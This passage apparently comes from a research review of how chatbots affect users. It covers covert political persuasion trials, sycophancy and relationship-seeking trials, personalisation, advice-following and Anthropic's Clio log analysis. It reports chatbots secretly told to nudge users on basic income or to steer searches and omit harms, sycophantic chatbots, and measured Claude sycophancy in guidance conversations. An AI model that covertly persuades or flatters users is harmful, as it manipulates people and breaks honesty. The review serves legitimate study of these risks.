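In all these persuasion experiments, the researchers made sure that participants would discuss or write about the topic. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would have to wait for the topic to come up or raise it itself, and raising it can draw attention. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once.

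Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants could bring a document of their preferences from the chatbot they already used. Because people may be more open to a familiar assistant than to an unfamiliar one in a survey, participants spent at least four weeks getting used to the platform before the experiment began.

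The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups (632 people) also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income inside a survey, while everyone else talked about autumn.

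Velez and colleagues picked basic income because they expected it to be easy to argue about covertly. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs, money and automation. They instructed the chatbot to wait for a natural opening and then add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation. If the woman who quarrelled with her brother had asked how to afford their father's care, the chatbot might have answered her and then added that a guaranteed income would make such decisions easier.

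Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect was significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers had registered in advance. The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. In a hypothetical referendum on a payment of $1,500 a month, covert persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

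The open conversation therefore reproduced the usual finding of survey experiments in the same population. This rules out the explanation that these voters were hard to persuade, in general or on this issue.

### Missed doses and weak doses

Velez and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Persuasive openings are rare in ordinary use, and the message does little when it arrives.

Openings were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks two thirds of the group had still not encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, only 60% of the covert group had come across basic income at least once, even with these additions and a topic chosen for its many openings.

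A simple calculation shows how much of the gap this explains. If the chatbot had no effect on people who never met the topic, the whole effect came from the other 60%:

0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057

Covert persuasion moved each exposed person by an average of 0.057 standard deviations, so the open conversation was still about six times as strong (0.36 / 0.057 = 6.3). If missed exposure were the only problem, covert persuasion should have moved the whole group, 60% of whom were exposed, by about 0.22 standard deviations (0.60 × 0.36). Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the roughly tenfold gap, and the smaller effect on people who were exposed accounts for a factor of about 6.

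Velez and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting people as exposed only if the chatbot argued its assigned side in at least one conversation, since it sometimes mentioned basic income without doing so. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people exposed by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 per exposed person. The upper end of the uncertainty range is 0.136, well below 0.36.

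The covert arguments were weak partly because they were short. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The arguments were also asides in replies to people who wanted to know something else. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots persuaded by presenting a lot of evidence and answering objections, which is hardly possible in a passing remark.

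More passing remarks did not increase the effect either. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the effect was no larger in the top third. With effects this small, the experiment could have missed a modest increase.

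Time may also explain some of the difference. Participants reported their views minutes after the open conversation, but may have done so weeks after a covert remark. Among people who had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect per exposed person was 0.14, about twice the overall figure. However, the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and these people used the platform differently from the rest. If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as that of the GPT-4o conversations in Britain, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 after a month. At equal delays, the open effect per exposed person might then be closer to two or three times the covert effect than to six times. Fading cannot explain the whole difference, because many people in the covert group first encountered the topic only in the last three weeks. Velez and colleagues had planned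 a second survey four weeks later that would have measured fading, but they dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

Another possibility is that people in the open conversation recognised its purpose and gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They did recognise its purpose: they rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade me" than the control group rated theirs. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that such compliance is not a serious problem in online experiments. They also point out that their participants changed their beliefs but hardly changed their willingness to share conspiracy theories, which would be odd if they were only trying to please the researchers.

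### Was the covert chatbot good enough?

In a separate experiment, both models on the platform, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, changed views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation when they argued openly. A weak result is therefore unlikely to mean that the models were incapable of persuading people.

An earlier test had also shown that the platform could shift attitudes. During the introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to argue to half of the participants that social media is good for mental health, and to give the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and by the end of the study, about nine weeks after the instructions had ended, it was 0.03 and no longer detectable.

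This shows that covert persuasion can work when people discuss the topic at length. It does not quite show that the basic-income instructions were strong enough, because the social media instructions were bolder. They told the chatbot to use the best available arguments, leave out the harms and steer web searches towards favourable evidence, while the basic-income instructions allowed one or two sentences. A company could use the bolder approach for every topic, but users would be more likely to notice.

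Some users noticed even the cautious version. The covert group was more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it was biased (0.12), and less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11). Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage companies from covert persuasion. The evidence for that is thin, since the covert group trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. People may also tolerate more from a product that holds years of their work and conversations than from one they joined for a study.

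### Beyond one topic and one platform

The experiment tested only basic income, an issue on which few people have strong views. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on abortion or immigration, where people have heard the arguments many times. That seems right for national controversies, but some questions are more obscure than basic income. In a local election, for example, a voter who knows nothing about either candidate may have no view for the chatbot to overcome.

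Payment probably increased exposure, because participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. But they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them wary. The researchers e-mailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, who were more politically engaged than voters in general.

The experiment used only written instructions to steer the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that training it to persuade would have made it more effective, at least in a longer discussion. A company could also make its chatbot lean left or right on every topic instead of promoting one policy, which would expose users to the bias far more often. Velez and colleagues reply that this would be easier to detect. Anyone can send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether the answers change.

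The calculation also changes for people who bring up politics themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote wants a detailed answer and may ask follow-up questions, so the conversation is closer to the open condition than to a passing remark. Such requests are rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when nearly 6% of American conversations with Claude concerned politics or social issues in the broadest sense, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On a service with a billion conversations a week, though, 0.01% would be 100,000 requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes growing use of AI to research political issues, so the share may rise.

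Persuaders can also start the conversation. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters. A campaign that texts a voter still has to get a reply, and the voter has no reason to trust it. The biased writing assistants do not need to start a conversation, since they respond to a topic the writer has already picked and can make a new suggestion with every sentence. No field experiment has yet measured these assistants' effect in everyday writing.

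Even a tiny effect could matter if it reached enough people. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of writing assistants, told Science News that changing the views of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election. A shift of 1 percentage point among two million voters would be 20,000 votes. But the plausible range for that shift runs from 1.6 points away from the chatbot's position to 3.7 points toward it. The estimate also comes from a chatbot that argued against each user's view. If a company favoured one side, its chatbot would often be talking to people who already agreed, and competing chatbots might favour the other side.

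## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

In one trial, a chatbot covertly argued about a public policy during eight weeks of everyday use, and people's views on the policy barely changed. Other trials of similar length have looked at more personal outcomes, such as whether people grow attached to a chatbot or become less satisfied with their friends. The average effects are mostly small, and whether they count as harm or benefit often depends on what the comparison group did during the trial.

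### Sycophancy, from one conversation to three weeks

Research on how flattery affects users began with single conversations. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict of their own with a chatbot, and asked 804 others to imagine themselves in somebody else's. Each of the 804 read about a quarrel in which members of a web forum had blamed the writer, and then read a chatbot reply that either affirmed the writer or agreed with the forum. Those who read the affirming reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 1.4 points less willing to make amends. These effects were two to three times as large as in the live conversations, probably because people with a real quarrel already have a firm view of it.

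In the live conversations, the affirming chatbot's replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person might see things. That may be why its users saw less need to apologise. Cheng and colleagues published the work in *Science* in March 2026 with a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. But an intention to apologise can change, for example if a friend hears the story the next day and takes the other person's side.

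Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran five studies, with 3,075 people, on how flattery affects people's relationships with their friends and family. In the first, participants said they wanted much more emotional support and recognition from people close to them than from AI, but about the same amount of information from both. In the second, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one on emotional support and recognition, but no higher on information. In the third, after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation (*d* = 0.18), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26).

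In the three-week trial, three groups each had 12 sessions with a different chatbot (sycophantic, neutral or challenging), and a fourth group had no chatbot. The sessions covered situations in which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. Because that model tends to flatter even when not told to, the researchers added a second step to remove any remaining praise from each of the neutral chatbot's replies. The sycophantic and neutral chatbots therefore probably differed more from each other than either did from an ordinary product.

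People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their social lives than people in the neutral group, by 0.20 standard deviations, but they did not spend less time with other people. They may have been less satisfied because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The neutral group felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. People with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied, but the researchers did not assign the gap at random, so something else could have caused both the smaller gap and the lower satisfaction.

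Satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Among the four main outcomes, the sycophantic and neutral groups differed reliably only in how much they preferred friends and family to the chatbot for advice (*d* = 0.19). The sycophantic chatbot did not make people feel less understood by others, less humble about their opinions or, on the whole, more superior to other people. It also did not improve or worsen their emotional well-being compared with the other chatbots. The evidence that flattery changes where people look for advice is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that it harms their social lives.

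In the fifth study, 500 other people tried all three chatbots without labels and picked one to continue with. More than half (54.6%) picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. But they had exchanged only three messages with each chatbot, and a longer trial suggests that first impressions of a friendly chatbot fade.

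### Relationship-seeking in measured doses

In the four-week trial that Kirk and colleagues reported in December 2025, the researchers varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend. They did this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers added a fixed list of numbers, *v*, to the activations at layer 31 of the open model Llama-3.1-70B:

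new activations = old activations + λ*v*

To find *v*, they generated nearly 16,000 training examples, each with a sociable reply and a distant one. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the sociable replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The multiplier λ sets the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot is warm and talks about its own feelings, at 0 it is the ordinary model, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

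A written instruction could also make a chatbot friendly, but users can override it. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models given written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with the steering dose, and the replies stayed coherent.

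The vector also raised the model's sycophancy score on standard tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Warmth and agreement rose together here, unlike in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Some of the effects of "relationship-seeking" may therefore come from flattery.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants a dose and either emotional topics or British policy debates. In a second study, they assigned 1,506 other people to the same conditions but for only one session, and surveyed them again about a month later.

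### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the drive to repeat it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every session how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, asking participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended.

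After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots (λ above 0) 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Both kinds of chatbot contributed about equally to this change, as ratings of the relationship-seeking ones fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. A developer who collected ratings only after the first session would overestimate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later. The two kinds seemed equally helpful throughout.

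Separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking chatbots. People who had used them were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues did not detect this effect a month after a single session. Distress rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster with the friendlier chatbots. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily routine, so they may have been reacting to the ending rather than gradually becoming more attached. The difference between the groups is better evidence of attachment, because all of them faced the same ending.

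Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5, and people liked the most effusive version less. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models released from 2023 to 2025 on relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about the same as the steered model at λ = 0.28, and newer models scored higher than older ones. If the trend continues, ordinary products could reach the dose with the largest effects without developers intending it. But the scores came from an automated grader that rated single replies, and people may react differently to a commercial model with the same score.

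As one measure of attachment, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once for the same pay. The 44% who stayed to say goodbye had reported much more distress than those who left. But on average, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ reliably, partly because many people with the coldest chatbot also said goodbye, so the behaviour only partly supports the questionnaire results.

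Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual participants and found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of them, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more will show this pattern. The main analysis counted even slight falls in liking, and being sad that something has ended is milder than craving it. The pattern is a reason to study heavy users more closely, but it does not mean that a quarter of the participants were becoming addicted.

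### No gain in psychosocial health

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude effects that researchers usually call small. People felt a little better right after talking to a friendlier chatbot, but this effect also shrank over the month.

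Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so these figures cannot show whether a month of chatting is better than none. To test that, the researchers compared participants with those in the single-session study. Both studies recruited from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between them, and those who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for a single session. Within the trial, people who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the people who discussed emotions were no worse off, and those who discussed politics had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations are a missed opportunity rather than a harm, which is plausible if the two studies' participants were similar.

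The trial also changed what people believed about AI. After a month, participants with relationship-seeking chatbots rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seems and 5 points higher on whether it really is conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on the second rating.

The results of this trial and that of Ibrahim and colleagues differ on one point. Participants in the British trial felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks, whatever the dose, while the Americans who used the sycophantic or neutral chatbot felt more understood. The trials used different models and topics, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

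### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They analysed data from 981 people.

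On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that their trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

After adjustment for minutes of use, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. But the type of chatbot also affected how long people used it, and they talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day but typed for only 4.4. Adjusting for something the treatment changed loses part of the benefit of random assignment, because someone who types for six minutes a day is probably a more enthusiastic user than someone who talks for six. The estimated differences in loneliness were also tiny, at 0.03 and 0.04, whether these are points on the four-point scale or standard deviations.

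In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting levels. However, the trial did not randomise how much time people spent, so this correlation is no stronger as evidence of causation than one from a survey.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) is another analysis of this trial. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a person. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what participants had been talking about.

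| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

This result is more convincing than the overall changes in loneliness because the group with impersonal topics serves as a comparison. Its members used the same product for the same four weeks and their preferences hardly changed, so neither familiarity with ChatGPT nor the time of year can easily explain the shift in the other two groups. Most people in every group would still choose a person.

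### Memory and personalisation

In September 2026, a team at Google DeepMind published *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial of personalisation with 992 participants. It lasted only five days, but people talked to the chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes each day. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and for a third, it received no information about them.

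Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to any of these changes. This fits the British trial, in which memory did not make the chatbot more engaging, and a friendly manner made people think it was tailoring its replies even when it had no memory of them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. That is likely, but the trial had no group that answered the daily questions without using a chatbot, so answering the same questions five times may have contributed.

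Personalisation affected some outcomes. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. But on the first day, the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember and only had instructions on how to personalise, so the wording of those instructions may explain the difference in that group.

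After five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had a profile from a questionnaire did not show the same drop for friends and experts. Three trials now suggest that people who discuss personal matters with a chatbot come to rely a little more on AI for advice, or a little less on people. The trials used different measures and comparison groups, so a flaw in one design is less likely to explain the whole pattern.

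### Do people follow the advice?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied whether people act on a chatbot's advice, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked participants two weeks after the conversation, and 60% reported following high-stakes recommendations about serious problems.

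These percentages do not measure influence. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a sore knee may already be planning to go, and someone told to sleep more can easily claim to have done so. Researchers could measure influence by giving the chatbot two reasonable recommendations, choosing one at random for each person, and seeing how many more people do what it recommended than the alternative.

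*People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that the advice did not make people feel better in the long run than a casual conversation with the chatbot did. Because people often followed the advice, it could still do harm if it were bad. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic chatbot gave more self-centred advice than the other chatbots, and people intended more strongly to act on it. If the woman who quarrelled with her brother followed such advice, it would affect him too, but these trials would not survey him.

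### A trial that found benefits

Some researchers build chatbots to improve well-being. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Sunnie, the chatbot in an app called Flourish, with 486 students at three American colleges. Sunnie talks briefly with users about their mood and then suggests an activity, such as a breathing exercise or paying somebody a compliment. Half the students got the app for six weeks and were told to use it at least twice a week. The other half went on a waiting list.

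By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the waiting group, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Their sense of belonging and resilience also changed more favourably, and their mindfulness did not decline, while the waiting group's did. Loneliness fell in both groups, as it often does once students have settled in, but slightly faster with the app. Without the waiting group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole decline, the problem that Fang and colleagues faced. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

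The evidence is encouraging but weak. Cachia and colleagues measured twelve main outcomes, and changes in six differed significantly between the two groups, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None of the six would remain significant after a standard correction for testing twelve outcomes, although all six favoured the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and a third holds shares in it, but the colleagues who collected the data had no such ties. Even if the benefits are real, the chatbot may not be their source, since a student who compliments a classmate may feel less lonely because of the classmate.

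In a smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with the games, and four weeks later the games had proved more habit-forming. With about 90 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, so this one could easily have missed benefits as small as those in the student trial or harms as small as those of the sycophantic chatbot.

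### How the comparison group changes the conclusion

These trials seem to disagree about whether chatbots are good for people, but they asked different questions.

| Comparison group | Trial | What a difference would show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Cachia and colleagues | The effect of getting the whole app | Whether the chatbot, the activities or the hope of improvement helped |
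| Word games | The 21-day companion trial | Whether chatting does more than another pastime | Whether both help, or neither |
| A neutral or colder chatbot | Ibrahim and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues | The effect of how the chatbot behaves | Whether people would be better off without one |
| The same chatbot, another topic | Shi and colleagues; Luettgau and colleagues | The effect of what people talk about | What the chatbot does to people whatever the topic |
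| None, only earlier answers | Fang and colleagues, for overall changes | That something changed over the month | Whether the chatbot caused it |

How to interpret the social satisfaction scores depends on the comparison group. The sycophantic group averaged 5.51 and the neutral group 5.70, a difference that fits two explanations. If people without a chatbot had also averaged 5.70, the sycophantic chatbot would have lowered satisfaction and the neutral one would have had no effect. An average of 5.51 would instead mean that the neutral chatbot raised satisfaction and the sycophantic one had no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues did include a group without a chatbot, but the paper's main text compares the sycophantic group's satisfaction only with the neutral group's.

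A null result is just as hard to interpret without the comparison. Luettgau and colleagues found that personal advice did no more for well-being than casual conversation. This could mean that advice from a chatbot is useless, or that 20 minutes of pleasant talk about anything does people some good.

The right comparison depends on the decision a trial is meant to inform. A developer choosing between a warmer and a cooler manner needs to compare two chatbots. A college considering an app needs to know what students would do without it. If some of them would see a counsellor, comparing the app with a waiting list is too easy a test. For a person with nobody to talk to at two in the morning, the alternative to a chatbot may be no conversation. None of these trials has a group that spent the same time talking to a friend, although many people worry that chatbots will replace those conversations.

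### Dropout

People who leave a trial can undo the balance that random assignment creates. In the British trial, 91% of those who had at least one session reached the end. In the three-week trial, 84% of those with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions. At the end of the student trial, 74% of the app group and 70% of the waiting group were still answering.

The ChatGPT trial lost far more participants. Shi and colleagues report that 2,539 people enrolled and 981 (39%) were included in the analysis. Many of the others had skipped daily tasks or surveys. People who keep up assigned conversations with a chatbot for 28 days are probably more diligent than most, and they may also like chatbots more.

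Dropout may also have made the groups unequal. Before the conversations began, 31.6% of people in the personal-topic group would have chosen AI for personal issues, compared with 20.2% in the impersonal-topic group. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. People who dislike confiding in AI may have been more likely to leave the personal-topic group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but people with different preferences may also differ in how readily they change their minds. The trial still suggests that personal conversations shift preferences, though perhaps by less than the table indicates.

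Dropout can bias a comparison even when groups lose participants at the same rate. Akbulut and colleagues lost about 10% of their participants, with no reliable difference between groups, and analysed only the people who finished. If some people quit the personalised chatbots because they found them creepy, and others quit the ordinary one because they found it boring, the dropout rates could match but the remaining groups would still differ.

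### Assigned use

Participants in these trials talk to a chatbot because researchers have asked them to, often on a set topic. In two short experiments with 944 people, Shi and colleagues tested whether wanting to talk to an AI affects how people rate it. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or with a stranger, and the researchers then assigned them one or the other, in most cases at random. Only people who had wanted the AI rated it clearly above the stranger, although an automated measure rated its replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted it. Long trials with assigned chatbots may therefore underestimate how much willing users enjoy them.

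Even people who had not wanted the AI became more likely to choose it next time. After five minutes with the AI, 70% of participants said they would pick an AI over a stranger for their next emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. Outside trials, people may similarly start confiding in a chatbot that they opened for work.

Participants also used the chatbots far less than the people whose use causes most concern. In the ChatGPT trial, they averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. These experiments don't cover people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours each night, and it would be unethical to assign anyone to do so.

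Researchers can follow such people without assigning anything, but then they can't compare randomly assigned groups. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The study links continued companionship to lower well-being and less contact with people. Its users had chosen the product for their own reasons and used it for much longer than any trial lasts. But 63% did not take the second survey, and people may turn to a companion because their friendships are failing. A trial could avoid both problems by recruiting people who already confide in a chatbot and randomly asking half of them to stop for a month.

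### Self-report

Almost all the outcomes in these trials come from questionnaires, which can miss behaviour that people don't notice in themselves. In the personalisation trial, the three groups reported equally intimate conversations, but when the researchers counted the personal details in the messages, they found that the number grew faster in the group whose chatbot had a memory.

Users' ratings of a chatbot may also be a poor guide to its effects. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) had people use three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. Participants often found the version without empathy more engaging and useful, but their step counts rose more with the empathetic versions. The study had only 13 participants, so this evidence is weak.

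Students given a well-being app know that it is meant to make them happier, and the waiting group knows that it has not had the treatment. This knowledge may affect their answers. The problem is smaller in the comparisons between doses or between neutral and sycophantic versions, where everyone has a chatbot and nobody knows how the others' chatbots behave.

Some outcomes, such as loneliness, need a questionnaire because only the person can say how they feel, but researchers can measure others more directly. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whom people said they would turn to, not whom they later turned to. With consent, researchers could count calls and messages to friends before, during and after a trial. These counts would also test the finding that the sycophantic chatbot did not change how much time people spent with others, which rests on participants' own reports.

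## Conversation logs from deployed chatbots

Conversation logs are stored records of what users and a deployed chatbot wrote to each other. Unlike most trial data, they come from people who use the chatbot for their own reasons, some of them for hours a day. They also preserve people's exact words, so researchers do not have to rely on users' memories of what they wrote. Companies hold most of these logs. There are far too many conversations for anyone to read, and many users would not want a stranger to read theirs.

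### How a company analyses conversations without reading them

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. It works in four main steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are close together.
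3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. A model checks the summaries and deletes any that contain private information.

Clio also drops groups with too few accounts or conversations. It might put the conversations of the woman who quarrelled with her brother in a group titled "Advise on family conflict over the care of a parent". Staff would see the group's title, summary and size, but not her messages. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

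When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it keeps the small groups too, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final output, but they cannot guarantee this mathematically. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside security paper, examines ways to extract private information from summaries like these.

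### Where errors enter

Each step can go wrong. The first model may miss sarcasm or invent a detail, the grouping may combine conversations that have little in common, and a title may describe only some of the conversations in its group. Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, which may change topic partway through.

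An accuracy of 94% is good enough to estimate how many people ask about programming, but not to count something rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a delusion. A classifier that finds all of these but wrongly flags one in 200 of the rest would flag about 600 out of 100,000 conversations, and about 500 of those would be false alarms.

Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flag is enough to flag the whole conversation, a conversation of 10 messages has about a 10% chance of a false alarm and one of 100 messages about a 63% chance. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, warn of this bias in part of their work, but for their main analysis of ChatGPT logs they had the classifier judge each conversation as a whole.

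### How common personal and political conversations are

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) automatically classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to a summary of the study by United Nations University, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. Users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is about 48 million messages daily.

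Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports a higher figure for a broader category. In roughly 6% of about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, people asked what they should do in their own lives. More than half of these questions were about health or careers, and 12% were about relationships, which is about 0.7% of all the conversations.

Whether personal use seems common therefore depends on what researchers count. Counting messages also gives a different picture from counting people. Someone who sends 50 messages about spreadsheets and one about a failing marriage adds little to the personal category, but has still confided in the chatbot. The boundaries between topics are also uncertain. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog review of the ChatGPT study, notes that the researchers checked their classifiers on only 149 conversations,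 and that human raters agreed only moderately about the topic. Such disagreements could considerably change the size of a category that makes up only 1.9%.

How common political conversations are also depends on the definition. The Anthropic figures from September 2026 that Velez and colleagues cite range from nearly 6% for politics and social issues in general to 0.01% for requests for a voting recommendation. Some users also want help influencing other people. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic used Clio to analyze conversations about US politics. Some people wanted an explanation of the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was campaign work that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

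Logs can also show how a chatbot's responses vary by topic. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People who asked about relationships objected to Claude's answers more often than others did (21% against 15%), and Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when people objected. The classifier was another version of Claude, so it may have missed the kinds of flattery it would produce itself.

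Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the conversations, users mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a doctor. Other users may have had such support and not mentioned it.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

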